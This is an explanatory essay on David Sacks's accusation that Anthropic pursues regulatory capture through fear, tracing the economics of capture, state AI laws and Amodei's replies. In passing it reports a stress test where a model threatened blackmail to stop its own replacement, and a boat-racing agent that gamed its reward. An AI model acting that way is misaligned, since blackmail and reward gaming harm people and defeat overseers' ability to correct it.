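# David Sacks's charge that Anthropic uses fear to capture AI regulation

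## The October 2025 post and what led to it

On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on artificial intelligence and cryptocurrency, posted two sentences on the social network X accusing the AI company Anthropic of spreading fear to win regulation that would serve its own interests. He was alleging regulatory capture, in which a regulated firm or industry shapes the rules to suit itself, for instance by making it costly for rivals to enter the market. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a wave of state AI laws that he said were hurting startups. He has since repeated and widened the charge.

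Sacks made his career in Silicon Valley, where he was chief operating officer of PayPal, founded the workplace messaging company Yammer, and co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures in 2017. He also co-hosts *All-In*, a popular podcast on technology and politics. Donald Trump made him White House "AI and crypto czar" in January 2025, and Sacks held the post until March 2026. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* noted that he was a special government employee, a status that caps an official's work at 130 days a year. He kept business interests of his own while serving.

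Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, was founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees. They included Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Jack Clark, a former technology journalist who runs its policy work. The company has long argued that frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, carry serious risks and that governments should regulate them. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) put the company's value at $60 billion in May 2025. About a year later, it was nearing $1 trillion and preparing to go public, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He's Building a God*. Anthropic was still a young company when Sacks wrote, but it was already as large as the established firms that theories of regulatory capture describe.

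### Regulatory capture, bootleggers and Baptists

In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. Governments have a power to compel that companies lack, and firms can profit from it by seeking subsidies, limits on new competitors, measures against substitute products (butter producers want to hold back margarine) and fixed prices. Stigler reasoned that cash subsidies are less attractive to existing firms than barriers to entry, because every newcomer to the industry can claim a share of the cash. He gave the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, the American airline regulator, which had not allowed any new trunk airline to start up since its creation in 1938. He hypothesized that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry,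 and added that regulation will often slow the growth of new firms. Sacks's accusation is a version of this idea, with one company in place of the industry.

Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" and that political scientists had described captured agencies before him. Their more serious criticism is of his evidence. Stigler found that in the early 1930s states with short rail hauls set tighter weight limits on trucks, and he attributed this to the influence of the railroads, which competed with trucks over short distances. But states with long rail hauls may have had fewer people, so heavy trucks put fewer of them at risk. His figures are therefore also consistent with laws made to protect the public. Stigler also assumed that private and public interests conflict, when a rule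 can serve both.

Sam Peltzman, who later put Stigler's theory into mathematical form, adds that good rules can also favor some firms over others. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes his examples, in which large drug companies bear the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective far more easily than small innovators do, and many smaller banks disappeared under the burden of the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010. A rule can therefore favor big firms even if no one wrote it for that purpose. But the biggest firms don't always come out ahead. By Stigler's figures, the oil import quotas of 1959 gave the smallest refineries quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 percent, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market.

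The economist Bruce Yandle supplied the analogy that best fits the Anthropic dispute in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, published in 1983 when he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. He observed that Baptists and bootleggers both support laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists do so out of conviction, and bootleggers do so because the laws shut down their legal competition. The politician who passes such a law gets a moral argument from the Baptists and resources from the bootleggers.

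Yandle returned to the theory in 1999 in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, stressing that the bootleggers care much more about a rule's details than its principle. They would back a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays, but never a ban on drinking it. The signs he told readers to look for were stricter standards for new plants than for old ones, and grandfather clauses, which exempt firms already in business. His main example was the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required every new coal-fired power plant to install costly scrubbers, even if it burned clean coal. Both environmental groups and the producers of dirty eastern coal celebrated the requirement.

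Yandle's two groups are normally separate, and the Baptists are sincere. He did allow for cases in which "the bootleggers show up in Baptist costumes", which is roughly what Sacks says of Anthropic. The theory is of some help in testing such a charge, since it directs attention to the fine print of the laws. It is much less help in judging sincerity, because a company that feared its own technology and one that only pretended to could lobby for the same bill.

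### The fight over state laws

Sacks's post followed five months of open conflict over who should regulate AI. In the spring of 2025, Republicans in Congress wrote a ten-year ban on state AI laws into President Trump's tax and spending bill. This moratorium was a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Axios's *New AI battle* reported that the White House backed it on the ground that 50 different sets of state rules would cause confusion and hold back innovation. Sacks called it the "correct small government position", according to Bloomberg's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws*. At an Amazon Web Services event on June 10, he argued more broadly for removing red tape that slows the development and adoption of AI, according to Nextgov's *Trump's AI and Crypto Czar touts AI policy that prioritizes U.S. proliferation* (2025).

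Much of the industry was on Sacks's side. The moratorium was the top priority of Microsoft and Meta, among others, according to Bloomberg's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing that he could hardly imagine complying with 50 different sets of regulation. By late May, Anthropic, by contrast, was lobbying members of Congress to vote against preemption, which irritated White House officials, as Albergotti reported. This fits poorly with a simple story of capture, in which the big firms want the rules. But it does not refute Sacks, because a rule can help one firm at the expense of others in its industry, as the scrubber rule helped eastern coal producers against western ones.

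Amodei made Anthropic's case in *The New York Times* on June 5, calling the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" in a passage quoted by The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*. He called the motives behind it understandable and granted that inconsistent state laws could be a burden and could weaken the country against China. But he objected that the moratorium would leave states unable to act, with no national policy in their place. He wanted a federal transparency standard that would require AI developers to adopt and publish policies for testing their models, and to say how they planned to reduce the risks they found. He too was willing to see state laws preempted, provided that a federal standard replaced them, and he wanted states to keep their laws narrow in the meantime.

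Amodei also used a frightening example from one of Anthropic's stress tests, in which a model that had learned it would be replaced threatened to reveal a man's affair to his wife unless he called off the shutdown. Readers will take this as disclosure of a real test result if they share Amodei's worries, or as salesmanship for regulation if they share Sacks's suspicions. Within days, and four months before Sacks, the libertarian magazine *Reason* made the core of his charge. Its article *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* argued that skepticism is in order whenever the head of an established firm asks for more regulation, and predicted that Anthropic would face less competition if Amodei got his way.

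On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the moratorium from the bill. According to *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025), the sponsors had already changed the outright ban into a condition on federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas then tried to save it by cutting the term to five years and exempting some laws, including ones that protect children. The deal collapsed when Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee withdrew her support, and even Cruz voted to strike the provision. Its opponents included a majority of Republican governors, state legislators and attorneys general of both parties, and parents whose children had died after harm online. Anthropic had also lobbied against the moratorium, though such a broad coalition hardly needed its help.

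On September 8, with no federal rule in sight, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California bill requiring developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety information and report serious incidents. Anthropic wrote that it would still prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington agreed on any. It also praised the bill's exemptions for startups and smaller companies. Amodei said the company did not want to hold back its rivals, or to "even just be accused of stifling competition", as quoted in KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill at the end of the month.

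Other events had also caused bad feeling between Anthropic and the administration. Amodei had publicly supported Kamala Harris for president, and Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* noted his absence from the dinner Trump gave for technology executives in early September. Anthropic had also turned down requests from contractors who wanted to use its models for some federal law enforcement work. Two senior officials told Semafor that these refusals had deepened hostility to the company inside the administration, as Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* a month before Sacks's post. This history helps explain why a short essay by Clark drew such a sharp answer, but it doesn't bear on whether the charge is true.

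### Clark's essay

Clark first gave the essay as a talk at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley, and published it on October 13 in his newsletter, *Import AI*. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) begins with his childhood memory of shapes in a dark bedroom that looked like creatures until he switched on the light and saw clothes on a chair. With AI, he says, the light is on and the creatures are still there. He calls the technology "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and complains that some people are spending huge sums to persuade the public otherwise.

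Clark says in a preamble that his argument does not depend on whether AI systems are self-aware, though the image alone suggests that he thinks they are alive. He is scared because they sometimes behave as if they knew what they were, and nobody can fully explain or predict what inside them produces this. But he also writes at one point that he is "sure it is coming to life", which goes well beyond the preamble.

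Clark means the optimism in his title. He expects AI to go further than almost anyone thinks and sees no technical obstacle to that. He is also hopeful about alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want, though he is not certain it will succeed.

Clark gives two reasons for fear. The first is that systems may pursue the wrong goal. His example is an experiment that he and Amodei wrote about in 2016, when both worked at OpenAI. They had trained a program to steer a boat in a racing game by rewarding it for points. The boat never finished the race. It kept circling to hit a barrel worth a high score, crashing into walls and catching fire. The designers had used the reward as a proxy for what they wanted, and the program learned to maximize the reward. Clark thinks that a language model trained to be helpful presents the same problem. His second reason is that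 AI has begun to help build its successors, by speeding up programmers at AI companies and by writing parts of the software that will train later models. He said in 2025 that this was not yet self-improving AI, but he could not rule out that a future system would have its own ideas about how its successor should turn out.

The essay contains little about policy. Clark wants AI companies to listen more to the public, including labor groups and religious leaders. He also wants the public to demand information from the companies, which would include Anthropic. "Force us to share economic data", he writes, and he wants the same for data on mental health and child safety and for details about misaligned systems. He does not propose licensing AI developers or name any bill. A suspicious reader could still find support for Sacks's charge in Clark's remark that a public crisis gives policymakers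 "air cover for more ambitious things", because he also predicts that a crisis will come and wants policy ideas ready when it does.

### The post and its four claims

Sacks replied the next day, quoting Clark's post. "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering," he wrote. "It is principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ..." Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported the words within hours. The Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee (2025), in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, interpreted them as a sign of frustration that had been building for months. The history of the moratorium supports Lee's interpretation. Clark's essay prompted Sacks's charge but offers very little evidence for it, since it asks for disclosure and mentions no state law.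 MeriTalk reported that Sacks also spoke of a "frenzy" on *All-In*, where he singled out recent legislation in California and Colorado.

The two sentences make four separate claims.

- Motive: Anthropic talks about the dangers of AI as a tactic, to get the regulation it wants.
- Mechanism: that regulation favors Anthropic over its competitors.
- Cause: Anthropic is "principally responsible" for the state AI laws, and so did more than anyone else to bring them about.
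- Harm: the laws damage startups.

The word "capture" combines these claims, but each needs its own evidence. Peltzman's drug companies gain from safety rules even if nobody designed the rules to benefit them, which would be mechanism without motive. Anthropic could believe every word of Clark's essay and still have been the main force behind the state laws. It could also have cynically tried to frighten legislators and ended up with laws that bind only itself and a few rivals of its size, in which case Sacks would be right about the tactic but wrong about the harm to startups.

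## Sacks's case and how he developed it

Sacks built his case over eleven months in posts on X, in interviews and on *All-In*, and never set it all out in one place. At first he argued mostly about Anthropic's political allegiances, then about its publicity, and later about the rules it was asking for. His arguments improved as he went because he began to explain how particular rules would shut out competitors, which a charge of capture has to show.

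### Anthropic's politics

Scott Wiener, the Democratic state senator who wrote SB 53, defended Anthropic soon after the October 14 post, and Sacks took this as a sign that the two were working together. Anthropic had endorsed the bill five weeks earlier, so Wiener would probably have defended the company even if it had no hand in writing it.

On October 16 Sacks answered Dave Lee's Bloomberg column, which had said that the White House was targeting Anthropic for its principles. He replied that Anthropic's own strategy was to "position itself consistently as a foe of the Trump administration", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash*. He also pointed out that the White House had recently approved the Claude app for government use, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. Amodei had given Sacks some grounds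 for the charge of opposition by once likening Trump to a "feudal warlord" and by criticizing the administration's handling of chip exports to China.

All this makes Anthropic look like an opponent of the administration, but it is odd evidence of regulatory capture. A company hoping to capture a federal regulator would normally court the people who appoint that regulator. The argument makes more sense if Anthropic was trying to capture regulation in the states, and four days later Sacks said that it was.

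On October 20, Sacks quarreled with Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, who had called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and disclosed that his venture capital firm had invested in it. Sacks called Hoffman "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump". In another post that day, he wrote that the "real issue" was Anthropic's plan to "backdoor Woke AI" and other rules through Democratic-run states such as California, according to Newsio's *Anthropic CEO disputes Trump AI czar David Sacks' claims*. "Woke AI" is the administration's term for models with a built-in left-wing slant. The term fits Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination by automated systems much better than it fits the safety disclosures in California's SB 53.

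Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser on AI, strengthened the point about blue states. Nolan reported that he accused safety groups of using their influence in California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country." An AI company usually sells the same model everywhere and would gain little by following one safety procedure for Californians and another for everyone else, so a single large state can in practice set the rules for the other 49, whose voters had no say in them. That is a serious argument for preemption, whether or not the rules are left-wing. It is weaker against Anthropic in particular, because Krishnan blamed an "AI safety industrial complex" that he said had long been allied with the left. If a whole lobby was behind the state laws, it is harder to hold one company "principally responsible" for them.

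Sacks returned to the political part of his case in March 2026, during a separate dispute between Anthropic and the administration. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and on February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Two days later Sacks reposted a 2024 interview with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and asked his followers to guess where the Biden administration's AI staff had gone to work "as soon as the admin was over"; his answer was Anthropic. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy site, reproduced the post along with Andreessen's story. According to Andreessen, Biden officials had said in meetings that AI would be "a game of two or three big companies working closely with the government", that the government would protect those companies from competition and control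 them, and that startups would not be allowed to exist.

If that account is accurate, it describes a government closing an industry to newcomers, which is almost exactly what Stigler had in mind, and the officials' later jobs would be suspicious. But it rests only on Andreessen's memory of private meetings, and his firm makes its money from startups. Sacks's post did not name the staff members or connect any of them with the remarks. Axios noted that Anthropic has also hired senior people from Trump's first administration, so its hiring may show only that it wants influence with both parties.

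Late that month, on *All-In*, Sacks called Anthropic "a political operation that's willing to get down and dirty" and said it had hired seasoned "political operatives in Washington". Benzinga's *David Sacks Slams Anthropic As 'Ruthless' Amid Pentagon Clash* reports that he was defending Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, against a report that Michael's investment in another AI company was a conflict of interest, which Sacks suspected was a smear. The remark therefore had little to do with state laws. The same week, a federal judge temporarily blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a "supply chain risk", finding it likely unlawful and possibly retaliatory.

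Sacks also stepped down as AI and crypto czar that week, saying his 130 days were up, and joined the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which he now co-chairs. The council gives advice and does not run policy. He has therefore made his later statements as a presidential adviser and investor, though the press still treats him as a leading voice of the administration on AI.

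### Fear as marketing

In April 2026 Sacks took up the "fear-mongering" half of his original charge. He argued that Anthropic habitually released alarming studies alongside its new models, citing the blackmail test that Amodei had described in *The New York Times* the year before. Anthropic did publish that result when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

The argument is cleverer than it may first look, because Anthropic could gain in two ways from a study in which a model schemes to avoid being replaced. The study suggests to legislators that the technology is dangerous and to customers that the model is smart enough to scheme. Manufacturers ordinarily have good reason to keep quiet about their products' defects, so it is fair to ask what a company gains by advertising them.

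The timing is weaker evidence than the content. Developers test a model before releasing it, and the release is the natural time to publish any results they choose to share. A company that was simply honest about its tests would show the same pattern Sacks noticed. His case would be stronger if Anthropic published findings that frighten legislators and withheld those that put off buyers, but he did not offer an example of that.

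Sacks went further in September 2026, after a resignation at Anthropic set off public alarm about AI. The researcher, Jacob Coxon, announced on September 8 that he had left because the industry was "gambling with our lives". Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), that fears of the technology were "becoming a panic". Two days after the interview appeared, Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks had suggested the resignation was "orchestrated".

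The conservative columnist Erick Erickson assembled the circumstantial evidence for this in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). He told readers that Anthropic's Claude wrote nearly all of the column, which is a reason to treat it more as argument than as reporting. According to the column, *The Wall Street Journal* published its exclusive 18 minutes before Coxon's post. The column also says the first three accounts to spread the post belonged to people whose groups receive money through a fund that directs the giving of Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor. Coxon had also held a scholarship from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, another early investor. Within days, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to create a cabinet-level agency to police AI.

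These details suggest that somebody planned the announcement. But people who resign in protest often speak to a newspaper first, and a small movement with a few rich donors will produce many such links without anyone coordinating them. None of it shows that Anthropic arranged for a former employee to accuse its own industry of gambling with people's lives, weeks before it hoped to sell shares to the public.

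The planned sale gave Sacks's allies a better argument about motive. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argued that Anthropic needs the AI business to remain an oligopoly unless it can keep up its extraordinary revenue growth. Erickson's column put Anthropic's losses from 2021 through 2025 at between $10 billion and $15 billion, while Meta, which gives away open-weight models, made more than $60 billion in profit in a single year. Anthropic cannot outspend a rival like that. If free models are only a few months behind the best paid ones, a rule that holds the free models back could be worth more to Anthropic than anything it could build with the same money. This shows that Anthropic has something to gain from regulation, as most companies do from some regulation, but not that the gain is why it asks for rules. Amodei was already warning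 about AI when the company had hardly any revenue to protect.

### What a rule costs a small company

Sacks's claim about startups depends on the fact that much of the cost of obeying a rule is fixed. A company has to hire a lawyer, write a safety policy and pay an auditor whether it has a hundred customers or a hundred million, so compliance takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue.

Suppose a law costs every company it covers $1 million a year. For a startup with $20 million in revenue, that is 5 percent of revenue, or the salaries of several engineers. In October 2025, when Sacks wrote his post, Anthropic reported a revenue run rate (its current sales projected over a full year) of about $7 billion, and $1 million is about 0.014 percent of that. The startup would pay 350 times as large a share of its revenue. By August 2026, Anthropic's run rate had reached $65 billion, according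 to a Bloomberg report cited in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026). Its share would then be about 0.0015 percent.

Chamath Palihapitiya, a venture capitalist who hosts *All-In* with Sacks, stressed the effect of 50 states each writing their own rules. If every state in the invented example imposed a separate $1 million cost, the total would be $50 million, two and a half times the startup's revenue but only about 0.7 percent of Anthropic's in October 2025. Real state laws would overlap, and a company could reuse much of its paperwork, so complying with all 50 would cost far less than 50 times as much as complying with one. It would still cost more than complying with one, which is why even people who want AI regulated often prefer a single federal rule.

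The arithmetic also explains why some of Sacks's allies say that Anthropic's sincerity doesn't matter. The startup pays the same $1 million whether Amodei is worried about AI or only says he is. Peltzman's drug companies are another example. This version of the charge is the most useful to anyone deciding whether to pass a law, because they can look at costs without having to judge Amodei's motives. But it leaves out much of what Sacks said, because a "strategy based on fear-mongering" is a claim about intentions.

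The example works against Anthropic only if the law covers the startup. SB 53 has exemptions for companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, as Newsio noted, and $1 million would be 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above that threshold. Sacks needed to show that rules could hurt small companies they did not directly cover, and he does so in his argument about open-weight models.

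### Open-weight models

Two months before he accused Anthropic, Sacks described the AI industry he hoped to see. A few developers would make general-purpose models, and startups would build specialized products on them to handle what he called "last mile" problems. Fortune (2025) reported that he saw open-source models as a check on monopoly and wanted more American companies to make them. A startup that can download a capable model for free does not have to pay Anthropic or OpenAI for access, or worry that they will raise their prices or copy its product.

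A startup could be exempt from every AI law and still suffer if a law made open-weight models scarce. This was Sacks's concern on *All-In* in July 2026, when he attacked the idea of labeling Chinese open-weight models as products of intellectual property theft. He said the label would "put a dagger through the heart of the entire American open source ecosystem", and that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), a Benzinga report, describes his reasoning that once a developer has released a model's weights, Americans can run and modify them on their own machines without sending data to China. He named two American companies, Thinking Machines and the coding startup Cursor, that had taken the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and trained it further on their own data.

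The accusation of theft concerns distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Sacks distinguished this from stealing a model's weights, which he agreed would be theft of software. OpenAI has argued in court, against *The New York Times*, that training on published articles is lawful, and Sacks said that Anthropic had defended the same practice. He argued, in effect, that by the companies' own reasoning, if they may train on a newspaper without paying for it, other developers may train on Claude's outputs. He thought that companies worried about distillation should improve their safeguards and enforce their terms of service.

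Sacks has a point about consistency, although reading a public web page differs from breaking a contract that forbids using a service to build a competing one. The argument is also the closest he came to Yandle's account of bootleggers, who supported only rules that shut down their competition. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and free ones directly threaten its prices. But a company whose rivals really were copying its product would make the same complaint, so the complaint alone doesn't show whether Anthropic is acting like the bootleggers.

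### A "DMV for AI"

In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said on *All-In* that several people he trusted had heard Amodei say that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Sacks called this "hubristic" and repeated the charge of regulatory capture. Anthropic's communications chief denied that Amodei had said anything like this. When Amodei published a long reply on X, Sacks pointed out that it did not address the quotation directly. The story is hearsay and would matter little without the argument about regulation that followed it.

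Sacks wrote that any new agency for AI would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue driver's licenses and are notorious for long lines. It would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval", Kahn reported, and would handicap the United States against China, which would not accept the same limits. Sacks described the disagreement as one about power, saying that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize".

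Unlike a fee, a queue delays companies, and a startup living on its last round of investment may run out of money while it waits. An agency that can withhold approval can also keep new companies out of a market altogether, as the Civil Aeronautics Board did with airlines for decades. But established airlines already had their routes and could keep flying them without new permission, whereas Anthropic releases a new model every few months and would have to join the queue each time. The queue would protect Anthropic only if the agency handled its models faster than other companies', which Anthropic might well achieve with a large staff of lawyers and former officials.

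Kahn, who disagrees with Sacks, concedes that big firms find compliance easier. He gives the example of San Francisco, where restaurant chains cope better with health and labor rules than family businesses do. Yet the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and hardly anyone would abolish food inspection to get more. He also notes that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labeling AI-generated content. Labeling rules are less demanding than an approval process, so this point only partly answers Sacks's worry about the AI race with China.

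### The antitrust waiver and Sacks's alternative

Sacks got his best material from Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published around September 12, 2026. Amodei proposed that the leading AI companies slow down together and let outside evaluators work inside their offices to confirm it. He wanted Congress to require transparency and third-party audits. In a passage that The Patriot Post quoted, he also wrote that "for antitrust reasons" it would help if the government mediated or at least enabled the companies' discussions.

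American antitrust law explains the request. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade, and an agreement to limit output is a standard example. If the four or five companies that make the best models agree to improve them more slowly, their customers get worse products than competition would have given them, so the agreement looks like a cartel even if the companies have excellent reasons for it.

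Constantin (2026) reported Sacks's reply on September 13 in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Sacks wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were free to slow down whenever they liked, since they were the frontier, and that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". He told them to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop demanding an approval process that would replace product liability. He also objected that METR, an AI testing organization Amodei had named as a possible evaluator, was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". He concluded that if the companies insisted on their own regulatory framework, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory ...".

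The demand that Anthropic prove its sincerity by stopping first is effective, but it ignores the reason for wanting an agreement. A company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to those that don't, and the technology arrives at almost the same time. In his essay, Amodei named commercial pressure as a cause of a "race to the bottom". The objection about METR is harder to dismiss. If a company and its inspectors have the same backers, its competitors have good reason to doubt that the inspectors will treat every company alike.

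Within about a week, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, for agreeing to slow down. The complaint draws on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). The alleged victims are paying subscribers (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, 2026). The suit makes "cartel" a legal allegation as well as an insult. It also supports Amodei's point about the waiver, since companies that might face such a suit have a reason to ask for one.

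By this stage the accusation extended beyond Anthropic. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk had both responded favorably to Amodei's plan. Musk, however, had endorsed Sacks's side of the quarrel with Hoffman a year earlier. A group of leading companies asking for rules together fits Stigler's theory more closely than one company asking alone. Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, shares the suspicion. He points out that Amodei is currently winning the race he wants to slow, and Karpf does not want AI companies to police themselves.

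Instead of an approval regime, Sacks proposed relying on product liability, market pressure and the companies' own restraint. Product liability lets people injured by a product sue its maker. It would appeal to someone worried about capture because a new company wouldn't need permission to enter the market. Erickson adds that an audit costs roughly the same for everyone, whereas liability grows with the harm a product does, so it would weigh most on the companies with the most powerful and widely used models. Replacing liability with an approval process could benefit those same companies, because a government certificate would then protect them from lawsuits. Constantin reports that the European Union will rely more heavily on liability from December 9, 2026, when it starts treating standalone software as a product under strict liability, which means that injured people need not prove the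 maker was careless.

Liability works well for harms that courts can price and companies can pay for. It does much less about the disasters that Amodei and Clark describe, since a lawsuit comes after the damage, and a startup whose model helped cause a catastrophe would go bankrupt before compensating anyone. Karpf would also reject the rest of the alternative. He calls the present arrangement, in which a handful of "unencumbered tech companies" race for market share, a recipe for the worst outcomes. In October 2026, Sacks attacked Anthropic's draft bill for setting its computation threshold too low, but granted that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

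## The replies and the question of motive

Anthropic's leaders replied to Sacks in the week of his post, again on October 21, 2025, and in August 2026. In the first two replies, they mostly argued that the company and the administration agreed. In the third, Amodei addressed the charge of regulatory capture directly and said which companies he wanted the rules to burden.

### The replies of October 2025

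Clark told Bloomberg that he found the attack "perplexing". He said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas and held "a slightly different view" in some. He explained that the company had backed SB 53 only because Congress had not acted, and that he would still prefer a single federal standard. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* also quotes his answer about startups on X, where he wrote that simple rules, with a threshold to protect small companies, could benefit "the entire ecosystem".

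Clark compared the disclosures he wanted to the labels on food, medicine and aircraft. Medicines and aircraft also need government approval, so the comparison is less modest than it sounds, and drug approval is one of Peltzman's examples of a rule that favors big firms. Clark also had a reason for wanting rules early that was unrelated to Anthropic's competitors. He hoped to avoid the "reactive, restrictive regulatory approach" that he said the nuclear industry had faced. That motive is selfish in a sense, but every AI company would benefit.

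In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) did not name Sacks. He listed a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon, an offer of Claude to federal agencies for $1, and a "good conversation" with Trump at an energy summit. He said Anthropic had opposed "a single proposed amendment" to Trump's bill, the moratorium, which the Senate then rejected almost unanimously. He answered the complaint about "woke AI" by citing a study from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that found an earlier Claude model less politically biased than most competitors' models.

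Most of this answers the charge that Anthropic was Trump's enemy. It does little to rebut the charge of regulatory capture, because having friends in government makes capture easier.

Amodei's point about startups is more relevant. He called them "among our most important customers", said that Anthropic worked with tens of thousands of them, and concluded that damaging them "makes no sense for us". This is true of startups that build their products on Claude, but Anthropic competes with startups that train their own models and loses sales when startups build on free ones.

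He also wrote that Anthropic was the only frontier company to restrict sales to Chinese-controlled firms, "forgoing significant short-term revenue." Giving up sales is better evidence of principle than a declaration. In the same passage, though, he urged the government to keep advanced American chips out of China, where developers make many of the free models that compete with Claude. That policy could protect both national security and Anthropic's prices, so his support for it doesn't show which he cares about more.

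### The post of August 2026

Amodei went further in an August 2026 reply to the investor Gavin Baker, denying that the only choice was between concentrating AI in a few companies through regulation and distributing it widely. He thought people in Silicon Valley underrate how much fair institutions can spread power, and gave the example of courts, which protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. He claimed that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage.

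He offered several examples. SB 53 exempts smaller companies altogether, as did SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Amodei said Anthropic had been ambivalent about SB 1047 and had objected that the bill's threshold was too low. The federal testing that Anthropic favored would be more rigorous for frontier models than for less advanced ones. A coordinated slowdown in the form Anthropic preferred would restrain only the best models while the others caught up.

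If Amodei is right about this, Sacks is wrong about how the rules work, whatever anyone's motives are. But a challenger escapes the strict tests while it is well behind and faces them as it approaches the frontier, which is also when it starts to take customers from Anthropic. Amodei welcomed reports that the Trump administration would test open-weight models "when they get closer to the frontier". Starting there makes sense for safety because more capable models can do more damage, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead might choose the same point.

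Amodei also supported a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an AI regulator modeled on FINRA. FINRA is a private body that oversees American stockbrokers and gets its money from the firms it regulates. A similar body for AI could probably hire better experts than a government office. But a regulator funded by its industry is an obvious candidate for capture, and Amodei's faith in "objective and fair institutional processes" does not remove that problem.

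He conceded that AI tends to concentrate power. He blamed scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to improve as developers use more computing power on them, and said that open-weight models merely shift power toward whoever owns the most chips. This plausibly explains why there are so few frontier companies, but it leaves open whether regulation would reduce their number further.

### Evidence of sincerity

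Sacks's phrase "strategy based on fear-mongering" implies that Anthropic's leaders do not believe their own warnings, or at least exaggerate them. An internal memo might settle the question. Without one, the evidence is the opinions of people who know them, what they said before saying it could benefit them, and what they have given up.

Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, drew on his long experience of "weighing corporate BS" and concluded that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He called Sacks's claim "a convenient line" for the White House and some of Anthropic's rivals. This is only a reporter's impression, but he had no obvious stake in the quarrel. Reid Hoffman also defended Anthropic, but his firm Greylock has invested in the company. Nolan reported that Hoffman's post also praised Microsoft, Google and OpenAI for trying to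 deploy AI "the right way", so he was hardly judging Anthropic's sincerity in particular.

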